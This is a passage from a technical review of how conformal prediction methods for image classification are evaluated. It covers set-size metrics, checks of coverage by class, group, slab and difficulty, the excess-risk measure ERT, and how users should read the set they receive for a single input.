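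| ViT-B-16 | 85.2% | 1.16 → 1.62 | 1.91 → 2.63 | 1.78 → 2.08 | 5.73 → 16.55 |
| EfficientNet-V2-L | 85.7% | 1.13 → 1.57 | 1.46 → 2.45 | 1.59 → 1.97 | 17.48 → 45.77 |
| ViT-L-16 | 88.2% | 1.05 → 1.34 | 1.29 → 1.75 | 1.41 → 1.65 | 9.20 → 23.75 |
| ViT-H-14 | 88.5% | 1.03 → 1.31 | 1.26 → 2.40 | 1.39 → 1.62 | 6.08 → 18.98 |

LAC has the smallest sets and APS the largest in every row, at both error levels. In four rows, the order of RAPS and SAPS changes between levels. With ResNet50, SAPS has smaller sets than RAPS at 0.1 but larger sets at 0.05. The reverse is true with EfficientNet-V2-L, ViT-L-16 and ViT-H-14.

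The paper doesn't report the spread between splits, but LAC's average size at α = 0.05 varied by about 2% in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which used the same numbers of images. The ResNet50 swap depends on a gap of 2.4% at 0.05 (5.08 against 5.20), so a user who calibrates once can't count on seeing it. The gaps in the other three rows run from 6% to 48%, more than random splitting would normally produce.

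We may still learn little about the two score functions from those three swaps. For a fixed score function, a stricter level can't lower the threshold, so the average size can't fall. But when α went from 0.15 to 0.1, the RAPS sets got smaller for five of the nine classifiers. With ResNet152, the average dropped from 2.69 labels to 1.82. This is probably because RAPS and SAPS have a penalty weight λ, which the experimenters retuned at each level to make set size track difficulty, not to make the sets small. RAPS at 0.1 and RAPS at 0.05 are then different score functions. LAC and APS have nothing to tune, and their average sizes rise at each stricter level.

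The experiments in the paper that introduced SAPS used values of λ tuned for the smallest sets. On ImageNet, SAPS gave smaller sets than RAPS, and RAPS gave smaller sets than APS, for all 12 classifiers at both error levels. The average set size at 0.1 was 2.98 labels for SAPS and 3.29 for RAPS. At 0.05 it was 7.55 for SAPS and 8.57 for RAPS, and two of the weaker classifiers, Inception and ShuffleNet, account for more than half of that difference. The paper reports medians of ten trials, again without a measure of spread.

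The same paper also compared SAPS with the version of RAPS most like it, which penalises every label after the first ($k_{\text{reg}}$ = 1). At α = 0.1 their average set sizes were almost identical on several networks, with 2.31 labels against 2.32 for ResNet50 and 1.82 against 1.85 for ResNeXt101. At α = 0.05 the SAPS sets were 5% smaller for ResNet50 (5.25 against 5.52) and 16% smaller for ResNeXt101 (3.83 against 4.56). This is consistent with the advantage of SAPS coming from ignoring small probabilities, which matter more at smaller α.

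Papers that print spreads sometimes highlight gains smaller than the spread. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* has an entry of 4.9 ± 0.8 labels at α = 0.05, with a reported reduction of 3.4%. That is about 0.17 labels, or a fifth of the spread. The reduction could still be real, because the spread of each average includes variation that the two methods share when they use the same splits. Comparing the methods split by split removes this shared variation. *Enhancing Conformal Prediction via Class Similarity* (2025) makes this comparison for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.05. Two variants of its method gave smaller sets than plain LAC in 91 and 98 of 100 trials, and smaller sets than plain RAPS in 93 and 100.

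### One number for many levels

Plotting average size against α gives a curve, and the simplest summary of a curve is the area under it. It equals the sum of the p-values, one of the ten criteria of Vovk and colleagues, because a label is in the prediction set at every level below its p-value. A label with a p-value of 0.3, for example, is in the set for levels from 0 to 0.3 and adds exactly 0.3 to the area. For one input x,

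$$\int_0^1 |C_\alpha(x)|\,d\alpha = \sum_{y} p^y(x)$$

where $C_\alpha(x)$ is the set at level α and $p^y(x)$ is the p-value of label y. The p-value of the true label averages one half for any valid method, if ties are broken at random, and the rest of the area comes from false labels. In the running example, the area is 0.59 for LAC and 0.80 for APS, so false labels contribute 0.09 and 0.30.

The trouble with the full area is that it counts levels that nobody would use. Of LAC's 0.59, 64% comes from levels looser than the model's error rate of 14.8%. Boman therefore stops at the error rate. If A is the model's accuracy, the metric is

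$$I_1 = \frac{1}{1-A}\int_0^{1-A} \overline{|C_\alpha|}\;d\alpha$$

which is the average set size over all levels up to 1 − A. In the running example it is 1.42 labels for LAC and 1.67 for APS. By the same argument as before, anyone who already has the p-values can compute it by capping each at 1 − A, adding them up for each input, averaging over inputs and dividing by 1 − A.

Vovk and colleagues show that weighting the levels differently amounts to transforming the p-values, and that scoring labels by their true probabilities stays optimal for any smooth, strictly increasing transformation. Boman's cap is not strictly increasing, so their result does not cover it. Still, LAC with correct probabilities has the smallest I₁, because it has the smallest average size at every level.

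A simpler option, also from Boman, is to report set size at the single level (1 − A)/2. That is 0.074 in the running example, 0.119 for Boman's ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 0.015 for the one on CIFAR-10. This choice is meant to make results from models of different accuracy a little more comparable, because no model can meet its level with its top label alone.

Both of these measures are a harder test for a more accurate model. Boman's SAPS sets averaged 9.60 labels with ResNet-50 and 11.1 with ViT-B16, although ViT-B16 is more accurate (81.07% against 76.15%). This may be partly because the average for ViT-B16 stops at an error level of 0.189 instead of 0.239, which gives more weight to strict levels. A hospital that needs 95% coverage needs it from any model, so the measures are better suited to comparing score functions on one model, which is how Boman uses them.

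Here are Boman's results for ResNet-50, as medians over 100 random splits with the middle half of the splits in brackets:

| Dataset | Accuracy | APS | RAPS | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.15% | 15.5 (15.2–15.8) | 9.92 (9.82–10.0) | 9.60 (9.49–9.71) |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.73% | 6.71 (6.51–6.84) | 4.92 (4.77–5.07) | 4.75 (4.63–4.90) |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.93% | 1.19 (1.16–1.22) | 1.35 (1.32–1.38) | 1.26 (1.23–1.29) |

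APS ranks last on ImageNet and first on CIFAR-10, and on both datasets the three bracketed ranges don't overlap. On CIFAR-100, the ranges for RAPS and SAPS overlap.

However, the reversal depends on fixing u, the random number in the score, at 0.001, as all these versions do. With a random u, the average set sizes on CIFAR-10 are 1.36 for SAPS, 1.39 for RAPS and 1.58 for APS, the same order as on ImageNet. Boman also used λ = 0.2 throughout and acknowledges that RAPS and SAPS may not have given their best results.

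Coverage can be summarised over several levels too. *Aggregating Predictions on Multiple Non-disclosed Datasets using Conformal Prediction* (2018) squares the difference between the observed and nominal error rates at each level, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The result grows with the number of levels, so results from two papers are comparable only if both used the same levels. Chance also keeps the result above zero in practice, even for a correct method, which typically scores about 0.017 over the levels 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 with 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test examples.

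### Do the strictest levels decide the average?

When α is near 0, every method returns almost all the labels, so a few very strict levels could dominate I₁. Boman starts the calculation at α = 0.001 to limit their effect, and argues that it is useful to know how quickly sets become manageable as α increases.

A rough check is possible for SAPS with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The paper that introduced SAPS reports 5.25 labels at 0.05 and 2.31 at 0.1. Since sets only shrink as α grows, levels above 0.05 can add at most 0.05 × 5.25 + 0.139 × 2.31 = 0.58 to the integral. Boman's average of 9.60 over a range of 0.239 implies a total of 2.29. So about three quarters of the average, or more, comes from levels below 0.05, which make up a fifth of the range, and the sets at those levels hold about 35 labels on average. (The two papers tuned λ differently, so the true share may be somewhat lower.)

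The first level, 0.001, has a large effect on I₁. Boman computes the average set size at 50 levels and joins the points with straight lines. If the levels are evenly spaced, the size at 0.001 has a weight of 1%, so every 100 labels in the average set at that level add one label to I₁. With 40,000 calibration images, the threshold at 0.001 is the 40th-highest score. I₁ therefore depends noticeably on a few dozen of the hardest images, some of which may be mislabeled.

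The problem is much smaller when there are few labels. A CIFAR-10 set can hold at most ten labels, so the first level adds at most 0.1. In the running example, levels below 0.05 make up 34% of the range and account for 43% of LAC's average. On ImageNet, I₁ mostly measures behaviour at levels that few papers report and few users would choose. Starting the integral at the strictest level anyone would use, perhaps 0.01, would fix most of the problem, and Boman is open to other limits.

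### Comparing whole curves

It is often better to show the full curves, because a single summary hides where two curves cross. The curves take almost no extra compute to produce, since the scores don't depend on α. Gao and colleagues define the set size curve as the expected set size at each error level for a fixed model, a fixed calibration rule and a stated population. They compare groups of people by taking the gap between two groups' curves at every level.

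The running example shows that changing the error level can reverse such a comparison. Suppose two groups are equally large, 20% of inputs are hard in group A and 80% in group B, and LAC uses one threshold for everyone. At α = 0.1, sets average 1.49 labels in group A and 2.94 in group B. At α = 0.4, which exceeds the model's overall error rate of 34%, the averages are 0.93 and 0.72. Group B now has the smaller sets because more of its inputs get no label.

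In this example the two groups get identical sets for easy inputs and identical sets for hard ones, so the whole gap comes from the mix of easy and hard inputs. At each error level, Gao and colleagues write the gap as a weighted average of the gaps within subgroups plus a term for the difference in mix. They also count reversals, which are levels where the overall gap and the gap within a subgroup have opposite signs. They score each reversal by the product of the two gaps, so a reversal in which either gap is close to zero gets a score close to zero.

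## Checking coverage on parts of the data

Set size curves show how far a classifier narrows the options for each group, but not how often the sets contain the true label. To find a failure like LAC's 58% coverage of hard inputs in the running example at α = 0.1, an evaluator has to divide the test examples into parts and measure coverage in each. The checks below differ mainly in how they choose the parts. They range from one that needs only the sets and the true labels to one that requires training a second model.

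These checks all start from a column with a 1 for each test example whose set contains the true label and a 0 for every other example. The coverage of a part is the average of its entries in that column. If the true coverage is 90%, that average has a standard error of 3 percentage points for a part with 100 examples and 9.5 points for a part with ten, so coverage on small parts can look too low by chance.

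### Sets of different sizes

Size-stratified coverage (SSC) groups the test examples by the size of their prediction sets and reports the lowest coverage of any group:

$$\mathrm{SSC} = \min_b \frac{1}{|I_b|}\sum_{i \in I_b}\mathbf{1}\{Y_i \in C(X_i)\}$$

Here $I_b$ contains the test examples whose set size falls in the b-th range. Some papers instead report the largest distance from the target, which also counts over-coverage.

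LAC returns one label for every easy input and two for every hard one. Its one-label sets therefore contain the true label 98% of the time and its two-label sets 58% of the time, so SSC is 58%. With 1,000 test examples, about 200 would get two-label sets, and the coverage measured on those would have a standard error of 3.5 points, so a shortfall of 32 points is far too large to be due to chance.

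The check works because, for a method without randomness, set size depends only on the input. If coverage were 90% at every input, it would also be 90% at every set size, so a size group far from the target proves that conditional coverage fails. A good SSC proves much less, as four methods at α = 0.1 show:

| Method | Coverage by set size | SSC | Coverage of hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | One label 98%, two labels 58% | 58% | 58% |
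| Rank score | Two labels 91.6% | 91.6% | 58% |
| APS, not randomised | One label 98%, four labels 90% | 90% | 90% |
| APS, randomised | Empty 0%, one label 98%, four labels 90% | 0% | 90% |

The rank score is the label's position in the model's ranking. The top label alone covers 85.2% of examples and the top two cover 91.6%, so the threshold is 2 and every input gets two labels. With only one size group, SSC equals marginal coverage and can't detect that the rank score covers hard inputs exactly as badly as LAC does.

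Randomised APS, by contrast, covers 90% of each kind of input, but it gives 8.2% of easy inputs an empty set, which never contains the true label. Grouping empty sets and singletons into one size range gives that range 90% coverage. But grouping singletons with pairs would give LAC 90% coverage in that range too, so the evaluator should fix the ranges before seeing the results.

A related check is the correlation between set size and hits, which should be about zero. It is −0.53 for LAC, but 0.16 for randomised APS, again because of the empty sets. It is undefined for the rank score, whose sets are all the same size.

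Real classifiers also produce set-size groups with uneven numbers of examples. *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations* points out that coverage in a group with most of the test examples will be close to the target almost automatically, because calibration targets that coverage over all examples together, but coverage in a group with very few examples can be far from it. The ten multi-label sets among 17,778 organ scans, described earlier, were one such small group.

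### Coverage by true class

Class-conditional coverage, $\hat c_y$, is the coverage among test examples whose true label is y. Estimating it requires enough test examples of each class. In 2023, *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* ran standard conformal prediction on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and got 89.8% coverage overall, but 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs.

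The paper argues that it is more natural to divide images by class than by individual input. A photograph of a dog always has the true label "dog", so its prediction set either contains "dog" or doesn't, and "90% coverage" has no clear meaning for that one photograph. Across all photographs of dogs, it means that 90% of the sets contain "dog".

The same paper popularised the average class coverage gap, CovGap, and later papers define several variants of it. K is the number of classes and $w_y$ is the share of test examples in class y.

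| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| CovGap | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_y \lvert \hat c_y - (1-\alpha)\rvert$ |
| Under-coverage gap | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_y \max(1-\alpha-\hat c_y,\,0)$ |
| Weighted under-coverage | $\sum_y w_y \max(1-\alpha-\hat c_y,\,0)$ |
| Worst-class error | $\max_y \max(1-\alpha-\hat c_y,\,0)$ |
| Share of classes on target | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_y \mathbf{1}\{\hat c_y \ge 1-\alpha\}$ |
| Macro-coverage | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_y \hat c_y$ |

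At a 90% target, CovGap counts a class with 100% coverage as ten points off. Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2026), in *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage*, prefer the versions that count only under-coverage, because CovGap penalises a method for exceeding the target. They are right if the concern is people whose true label is missing from the set, since over-coverage is already reflected in the set size.

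The best method can also depend on the measure. Lavi and colleagues replace the model's probabilities with ones based partly on label frequencies among similar calibration examples. Their method had the most classes on target in 15 of 16 comparisons against five others. But it was not consistently best on weighted under-coverage or worst-class error, because it still uses one threshold for all classes and can leave a few hard ones far below target.

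All of these measures are less reliable when classes have few test examples. If a method covers every class exactly 90% of the time, its CovGap is 0 with an unlimited test set, but chance alone raises it to about 2.4 points with 100 test examples per class and about 7 with ten. The worst-class error is even more sensitive to this. With 1,000 classes and ten test examples of each, the same method would have at least one class with measured coverage of 50% or lower about four times in five.

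The share of classes on target depends on how many test examples each class has. A class with true coverage of exactly 90% meets the target about half the time on a very large test set, but 74% of the time on ten examples, where covering nine is enough. So even a method with exactly 90% coverage in every class usually won't have every class on target. In Lavi and colleagues' results on ImageNet, standard LAC had 49.9% of classes on target with 1.8 labels per set, and standard APS had 65.5% with 35.2 labels. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set with only ten images per class, APS had 71%, which is about what such a method would get.

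A class check can also miss a failure entirely. In the running example, suppose each of the five labels is equally likely to be ranked first, second and so on. Then all five classes contain the same mix of easy and hard inputs, and LAC covers each class 90% of the time. Every gap in the table is zero, but coverage of hard inputs is still 58%.

#### What better class coverage costs

The 2023 paper tested three ways of setting thresholds. The standard method has one threshold for all classes, and the classwise method has one for each class. The third, which the paper introduced, clusters classes whose scores have similar distributions and gives each cluster a threshold. Classes with too little data for clustering fall back on the common one. The experiments used four image datasets with 100 to 1,000 classes, three score functions and ten random splits, all at α = 0.1. These are the ImageNet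 results for LAC, as CovGap in percentage points followed by average set size:

| Calibration images per class, on average | Standard | Classwise | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2; 1.9 labels | 7.7; 354.4 labels | 4.9; 2.5 labels |
| 20 | 5.2; 1.9 labels | 5.4; 23.0 labels | 3.9; 2.7 labels |
| 50 | 5.3; 1.9 labels | 3.4; 5.1 labels | 3.1; 2.6 labels |
| 75 | 5.2; 1.9 labels | 2.8; 4.2 labels | 2.8; 2.7 labels |

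The classwise method is the only one of the three that guarantees 90% coverage for every class, but with ten images per class it has the largest gap, because each class's coverage varies widely between calibration sets. For exactly ten examples, the Beta distribution gives an expected gap of 6.6 points even with unlimited test data. Classes with fewer than nine examples appear in every set, so their coverage is 100%, ten points above the target.

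Changing the score function can reduce CovGap as much as changing the thresholds. With the standard method on ImageNet, LAC had a CovGap of 5.2 with 1.9 labels per set, RAPS had 3.0 with 5.1 labels, and APS had 2.6 with 26 labels. Clustered LAC with 50 images per class had about the same CovGap as standard RAPS, but half as many labels per set.

Rare classes are harder. Marginal coverage weights each class by its share of the data, so classes that together make up 5% of the examples could have no coverage at all if the rest reached 94.7%. In the plant data from *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, which appeared earlier, the classifier gives rare species probabilities near zero, and a single LAC cut-off leaves them out. One of the paper's methods falls between the standard and classwise results given earlier, all at α = 0.1:

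| Method | Average set size | Species with coverage of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LAC | 1.57 | 421 of 1,081 |
| LAC adjusted for class frequency | 2.57 | 180 |
| Classwise LAC | 780 | 0 |

The frequency adjustment divides the model's probability for each species by the species' frequency. A rare plant with a probability of 0.02 and a frequency of 0.0001 gets a ratio of 200, and a common one with a probability of 0.5 and a frequency of 0.01 gets 50, so the rare plant enters the set first. If the probabilities are correct, this ordering gives the highest macro-coverage for any given average set size. Here one extra label per set more than halves the number of badly covered species.

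The paper's other method takes a weighted average of the standard and classwise thresholds. With 99% of the weight on the classwise threshold, sets averaged 7.6 labels instead of 780. On a dataset of 8,142 animal and plant species, the same change reduced the average from 7,430 to 55.8. But the method has a weaker guarantee of only 80% marginal coverage at α = 0.1, though coverage in the experiments stayed close to 90%.

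Coverage on rare classes is about as hard to measure as it is to achieve. In the plant data, 69% of species have fewer than ten test photographs. A species with two test photographs and a true coverage of 90% would count as badly covered 19% of the time. The paper's smaller version of the data has 100 test photographs of each species, so that individual species can be measured reliably. Only 330 of the 1,081 species had enough photographs to be included, so coverage can't be checked individually for the rarest species, which the exercise was meant to protect.

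### Named groups

Evaluators often know in advance which groups matter, such as patients grouped by hospital, photographs by camera type or people by age band. They can then measure coverage in each group. A common summary is the lowest of these coverages, also called feature-stratified coverage. The check requires a group label for each test example and enough examples in each group to keep the standard errors small.

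A group can also be a set of classes. The long-tail paper gave extra weight in the score to the 33 plant species with a conservation status such as "endangered" or "vulnerable". Coverage of these species rose with the weight, sets grew slightly, and coverage of the other species did not visibly change.

Coverage on a named group can make a serious failure on hard inputs look minor, because the group also contains easy inputs. In the running example, a group in which 30% of inputs are hard has LAC coverage of 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 58% = 86%. This is only four points below the 90% target, and it takes about 300 examples from the group to make such a gap twice its standard error. A group with the average mix of easy and hard inputs has 90% coverage, so checking it reveals no failure.

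When there are no natural groups, many papers cluster the inputs by their features and compute CovGap over the clusters. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* suggests weighting each cluster by its size, so that CovGap estimates the average distance between the coverage at an input and the target coverage. The estimate is poor unless the clusters happen to separate well-covered inputs from badly covered ones, which they rarely do when there are many features.

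### Worst-slab coverage

Worst-slab coverage (WSC) searches for the bad group instead of requiring the evaluator to name it. It applies to inputs described by a list of numbers, either measured features or a neural network's internal representation of an image. Pick a direction v, which gives each feature a weight, and compute the weighted sum v·x for every input. A slab contains the inputs whose sum lies between two limits a and b:

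$$\mathrm{WSC} = \min_{v,\,a<b}\;\mathrm{coverage}\{\,i : a \le v \cdot X_i \le b\,\} \quad \text{over slabs with at least a share } \delta \text{ of the data}$$

A typical δ is 0.1, and the directions are usually random.

If difficulty rises steadily along some direction, WSC can find the hard end. It will miss a region that no pair of parallel cuts can isolate, such as a small pocket in the middle of the data, and it works poorly with categorical features.

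The main weakness of WSC is that it reports a failure even if coverage is perfect, because the minimum of many noisy averages is lower, on average, than any one of them. To measure this effect, *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics* drew hits at random, independently of the inputs, so that conditional coverage held by construction. WSC still fell below the target, and it fell further as the number of features grew.

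To remove this bias, one can choose the worst slab on one half of the test data and measure its coverage on the other half. Another remedy, which works for nearly every check in this section, is to shuffle the column of hits among the test examples, rerun the check, and repeat both steps a few hundred times. The shuffled results show what to expect when coverage is unrelated to the input, and the real result matters only if it is clearly worse.

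### Difficulty bins

Set size is a poor guide to difficulty when most sets have the same size. The rank of the true label doesn't separate the images well either, because a classifier with 80% accuracy ranks the true label first for 80% of them, so most groups of equal size would contain only rank-one images. Grouping by anything that depends on the true label is also misleading. In the running example, non-randomised APS covers 90% of hard inputs but none of those whose true label ranks fifth.

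*Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations* measures difficulty from the input and the model alone. It adds a little random noise to an image several times, and averages the similarity between the model's output on the original and on each noisy copy:

$$E(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\text{noise}_l)\big)$$

An image is easy if the output hardly changes. The evaluator sorts the test images by E, splits them into groups of equal size and reports the largest gap between any group's coverage and the target. The paper calls this T-CV. On ImageNet, the true label's average rank generally improved as E rose, which supports using E to measure difficulty.

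The ImageNet results described earlier, averaged over nine classifiers, come from this check. At α = 0.1, LAC's worst group was 19 to 46 points off target, depending on the classifier, and APS's was 4 to 15 points off. With 50 groups of 400 images each, even a perfect method's worst group would be about 4 points off by chance. For most of the nine classifiers, APS's error was therefore close to the smallest this test can detect. RAPS and SAPS varied much more, from about 4 points on some classifiers to 27 and 29 on others.

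The paper's own method, which calibrates LAC separately within difficulty groups, was 4 to 7 points off. It did well partly because it calibrates on the same measure of difficulty that the check uses to form its groups. An independent check, such as coverage by class, would be more convincing.

The paper also offers T-SS, which measures the strength of the linear relation between a group's average set size and the average rank of its true labels. The paper compares how well T-SS and four older measures track whether harder groups of images get larger sets on average, as they should. T-SS had the strongest correlation with this property in 24 of 36 combinations of classifier and score function. But T-SS doesn't involve coverage, so a method can do well on it and still return sets that are too small for hard images.

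Difficulty bins require extra model runs for every test image. The noise also has to be mild, because strong noise changes the output for almost any image. An image that the model gets confidently wrong, with or without noise, counts as easy, and the many hits in the easy bin would hide the miss.

### Predicting hits and misses

Each check so far uses a fixed rule to form groups. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (ICML 2026) replaces the rule with a trained classifier. If every input had 90% coverage, the input would not help predict whether its set contains the true label, and the best forecast would always be 0.9. If a model forecasts better than that, conditional coverage fails.

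The resulting measure is the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT). Let $z_i$ be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, h a classifier that estimates the probability of a hit from the input, and ℓ a loss for which reporting the true probability is optimal. Then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ERT}}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\ell(1-\alpha,\, z_i) - \ell(h(X_i),\, z_i)\Big]$$

The procedure uses cross-validation, so that no forecast comes from a model trained on the same example:

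1. Record the hit or miss for each test example.
2. Split the test examples at random into five parts.
3. For each part, train h on the other four to predict hits from inputs, and use it to forecast the hits in the part left out.
4. Average the difference in loss between the constant forecast 1 − α and h.

The squared loss, (forecast − z)², gives a version called L₂-ERT. In the running example, forecasting 0.9 for every LAC set gives an average squared loss of 0.0900. Forecasting 0.98 for easy inputs and 0.58 for hard ones gives 0.0644. The difference, 0.0256, equals the average squared distance between each group's coverage and the 0.9 target, 0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.32².

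A squared distance is hard to interpret, so the paper recommends L₁-ERT, which estimates the average distance. Its loss depends only on whether h's forecast is above or below the target. At a 90% target, a forecast above 0.9 gains 0.1 for a hit and loses 0.9 for a miss, and the signs are reversed for a forecast below 0.9. For LAC the average gain is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.128, so coverage is 12.8 percentage points from the target on average.

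ERT also separates over-coverage from under-coverage. For LAC, each contributes 0.064 to the L₁-ERT. The two are always equal when marginal coverage is exactly on target, because over-coverage on some inputs has to balance under-coverage on others. Non-randomised APS has an L₁-ERT of 0.064, all from over-coverage of easy inputs. The rank score, which showed no problem under SSC, has an L₁-ERT of 0.144, of which 0.064 comes from under-coverage. Randomised APS has an L₁-ERT of 0.

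No classifier can have a lower expected loss than the true hit probabilities, so ERT is, in expectation, a lower bound on the true value. A weak classifier therefore makes coverage look better than it is. An estimate from a finite test set can still be above the true value, or below zero, by chance.

#### A test with a known answer

The paper compared ERT with older checks on synthetic data where the true coverage at every input is known. Each input has eight features between −1 and 1, and the outcome is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Only the first feature affects the spread of the outcome, which is smallest when that feature is 0 and five times larger when it is −1 or 1.

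One method gives every input the same interval, calibrated on 3,000 examples for 90% coverage. It covers the inputs in the middle too often and those at the ends too rarely, and its true average distance from the target is 0.098. The other method, the oracle, uses the true distribution and has perfect conditional coverage. These are the results on 1,500 test points:

| Check | Same interval for all | Oracle |
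|---|---|---|
| L₁-ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| L₂-ERT | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| CovGap over clusters of inputs | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Lowest coverage of any cluster | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| Size-stratified coverage, as a gap | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Correlation of size and hits | 0.000 | 0.019 |

L₁-ERT was within 0.007 of the true value for the faulty method and close to zero for the oracle. The faulty method scored slightly better than the oracle on the size-based checks because all its intervals have the same length.

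CovGap was nearly the same for the two methods. The paper sets the number of clusters for its cluster-based estimator by a fourth-root rule, which gives about six clusters of 250 for 1,500 points. Even with perfect coverage, chance alone would give a CovGap of about 0.015, which is about what the table shows for both methods. The clustering also uses all eight features, so it mostly groups inputs by the seven that don't matter.

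WSC was roughly right about the faulty method. That method's worst slab holding a tenth of the inputs lies at one end of the first feature, and its true coverage is about 73%. But WSC reported 79% for the oracle, whose worst slab has a true coverage of 90%. On its own, the 79% would make a perfect method look badly flawed. The two methods still had nearly the same CovGap with 5,000 test points, and WSC was still unreliable for the oracle with 50,000.

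#### Where ERT falls short

The measured ERT depends on the classifier. The paper tried seven classifiers on eight real regression datasets and calculated what share of the largest L₁-ERT found on each dataset they recovered, on average. The best, a pretrained model for tabular data, recovered 73%. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, recovered 69% and took about 2.4 seconds per 1,000 examples on an ordinary processor, so the paper suggests it as the default. Averaging within clusters, as CovGap does, recovered 34%. ERT values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same classifier and similar amounts of test data.

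A score function could also rank higher merely because its failures are harder to learn. Still, the paper's main experiments show the expected pattern: across 12 regression datasets, methods designed for conditional coverage had the lowest L₁-ERT, usually with larger sets. On the bank8FM dataset, dividing each error by an estimate of its local spread reduced L₁-ERT from 0.098 to 0.014 and increased the average interval length by 12%.

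There is much less evidence for classification. In a small trial on four image datasets, the paper compared LAC with a non-randomised APS-type score. L₁-ERT was lower for LAC on all four, the opposite of what theory predicts for a good model. KL-ERT, a version based on logarithmic loss, was negative in five of the eight cases. In those cases the trained classifier did worse than the constant forecast, so the results are uninformative.

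On CIFAR-100 the two versions ranked the methods in opposite order. LAC had an L₁-ERT of only 0.007, against 0.041 for the APS type, but a KL-ERT of 0.409, against 0.191. The paper attributes the difference to LAC's empty sets, where coverage is zero and the logarithmic loss is severe. Both numbers are lower bounds, so LAC's low L₁-ERT does not rule out the failure its high KL-ERT shows. At any error level from 0.05 to 0.2, a KL-ERT of 0.409 requires coverage to be at least 13 percentage points off target on average, so LAC's L₁-ERT of 0.007 missed nearly all of the deviation.

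Images raise a further difficulty because the input may fully determine the label. If it does, every set built without randomness is certain to contain the true label or certain to miss it. At 90% marginal coverage, the true average distance between coverage at each input and 90% is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for every such method. ERT is still useful as a measure of how well a particular classifier can predict the misses, but it no longer estimates a quantity that differs between methods.

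### Which checks fit which test set

The number of misses limits every check more than the number of test examples does. A test set of 1,500 examples has about 150 misses at α = 0.1, which was enough for L₁-ERT in the synthetic test. At α = 0.01 it has about 15, and getting 150 would take 15,000 examples.

| | Up to a few thousand test examples | Tens of thousands or more |
|---|---|---|
| Few classes | SSC, coverage of every class, named groups, L₁-ERT | The same, plus difficulty bins and L₂-ERT |
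| Many classes | SSC, classes pooled by frequency, named groups, L₁-ERT | The same, plus under-coverage gap and worst class among classes with about 100 test examples |

With ten balanced classes, 1,000 test examples give 100 per class and a standard error of 3 points on each class's coverage, so the evaluator can report all ten coverages. With 1,000 classes, the same precision takes 100,000 examples. The practical alternative is to pool classes, for example by sorting them by number of training examples, cutting them into five groups and reporting the coverage of each group. This shows whether rare classes do worse as a whole, but not which ones.

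A few hundred test examples are too few even for L₁-ERT. At α = 0.1, 200 examples contain about 20 misses, and each of the five classifiers trains on about 16 of them. A test set this small can support at most SSC with two size ranges and coverage on one or two named groups.

WSC is worth running only when the inputs have a handful of numerical features. Half of the data should be used to find the slab and the other half to measure its coverage. For images, L₁-ERT should use a classifier trained on the network's internal representation, and the report should name that classifier. Difficulty bins are a good complement when extra runs of the model take little compute, since they require no training.

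A clear failure on any one check is evidence of a coverage problem, even if the method passes the others, provided that the evaluator chose the groups in advance or compared the result with shuffled hits. Passing every check is weaker evidence of good coverage, because each check can detect only the failures that show up in the groups it uses. If the evaluator changes the score function or its λ in response to a failed check, the revised method needs a fresh test set, because the evaluator used the old one to choose it.

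## What the size of one set tells its user

Checking coverage takes hundreds or thousands of test examples, but someone using a conformal classifier usually has one input and one set. A doctor who gets back {melanoma, psoriasis} wants to know how far to trust that set, and can't learn this directly from marginal coverage or average set size.

### A single label is not a 90% chance

A 90% coverage target applies to the average over all sets, so when a classifier returns just one label, the chance that the label is right can be higher or lower than 90%. In the running example, LAC's single-label sets are right more than 90% of the time at this target. Single labels can also be much less reliable than the target. At α = 0.2, where the target is 80%, randomised LAC gives a single label to 24% of hard inputs, and that label is right only 34% of the time.

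The guarantee only loosely limits how often singletons can be wrong. At α = 0.1, at most 10% of all sets should miss the true label. If 60% of the sets are singletons, up to 10/60, or about 17%, of the singletons can be wrong. If fewer than 10% are singletons, all of them can be wrong.

Measuring coverage separately for each set size, as size-stratified coverage does, gives a better figure. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) did this for ImageNet photographs, using RAPS with a 95% target. The set held at most one label for 13,967 photographs, and 96.1% of those sets contained the true label. A user of that system could reasonably treat a singleton as about 96% likely to contain the true label, if the photograph resembled the test photographs and the user knew nothing else about it.

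Users often have information that the model lacks. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that organisations often keep an expert in charge because the expert may have such information. If a photographer heard the animal behind the hedge meow, "cat" is a good answer even when the set is {fox, dog}. Even perfect conditional coverage would condition only on the model's input.

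Hullman and colleagues compare the mistake about singletons to a common misreading of 95% confidence intervals, in which people apply the 95% to the one interval in front of them. Jessica Hullman's blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* lists four misreadings from medical papers, the first of which is close to this mistake. Her example is a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that recommends conformal prediction as a source of "personalized" uncertainty. The set depends on the patient's data, but the 90% coverage applies to the whole population of patients.

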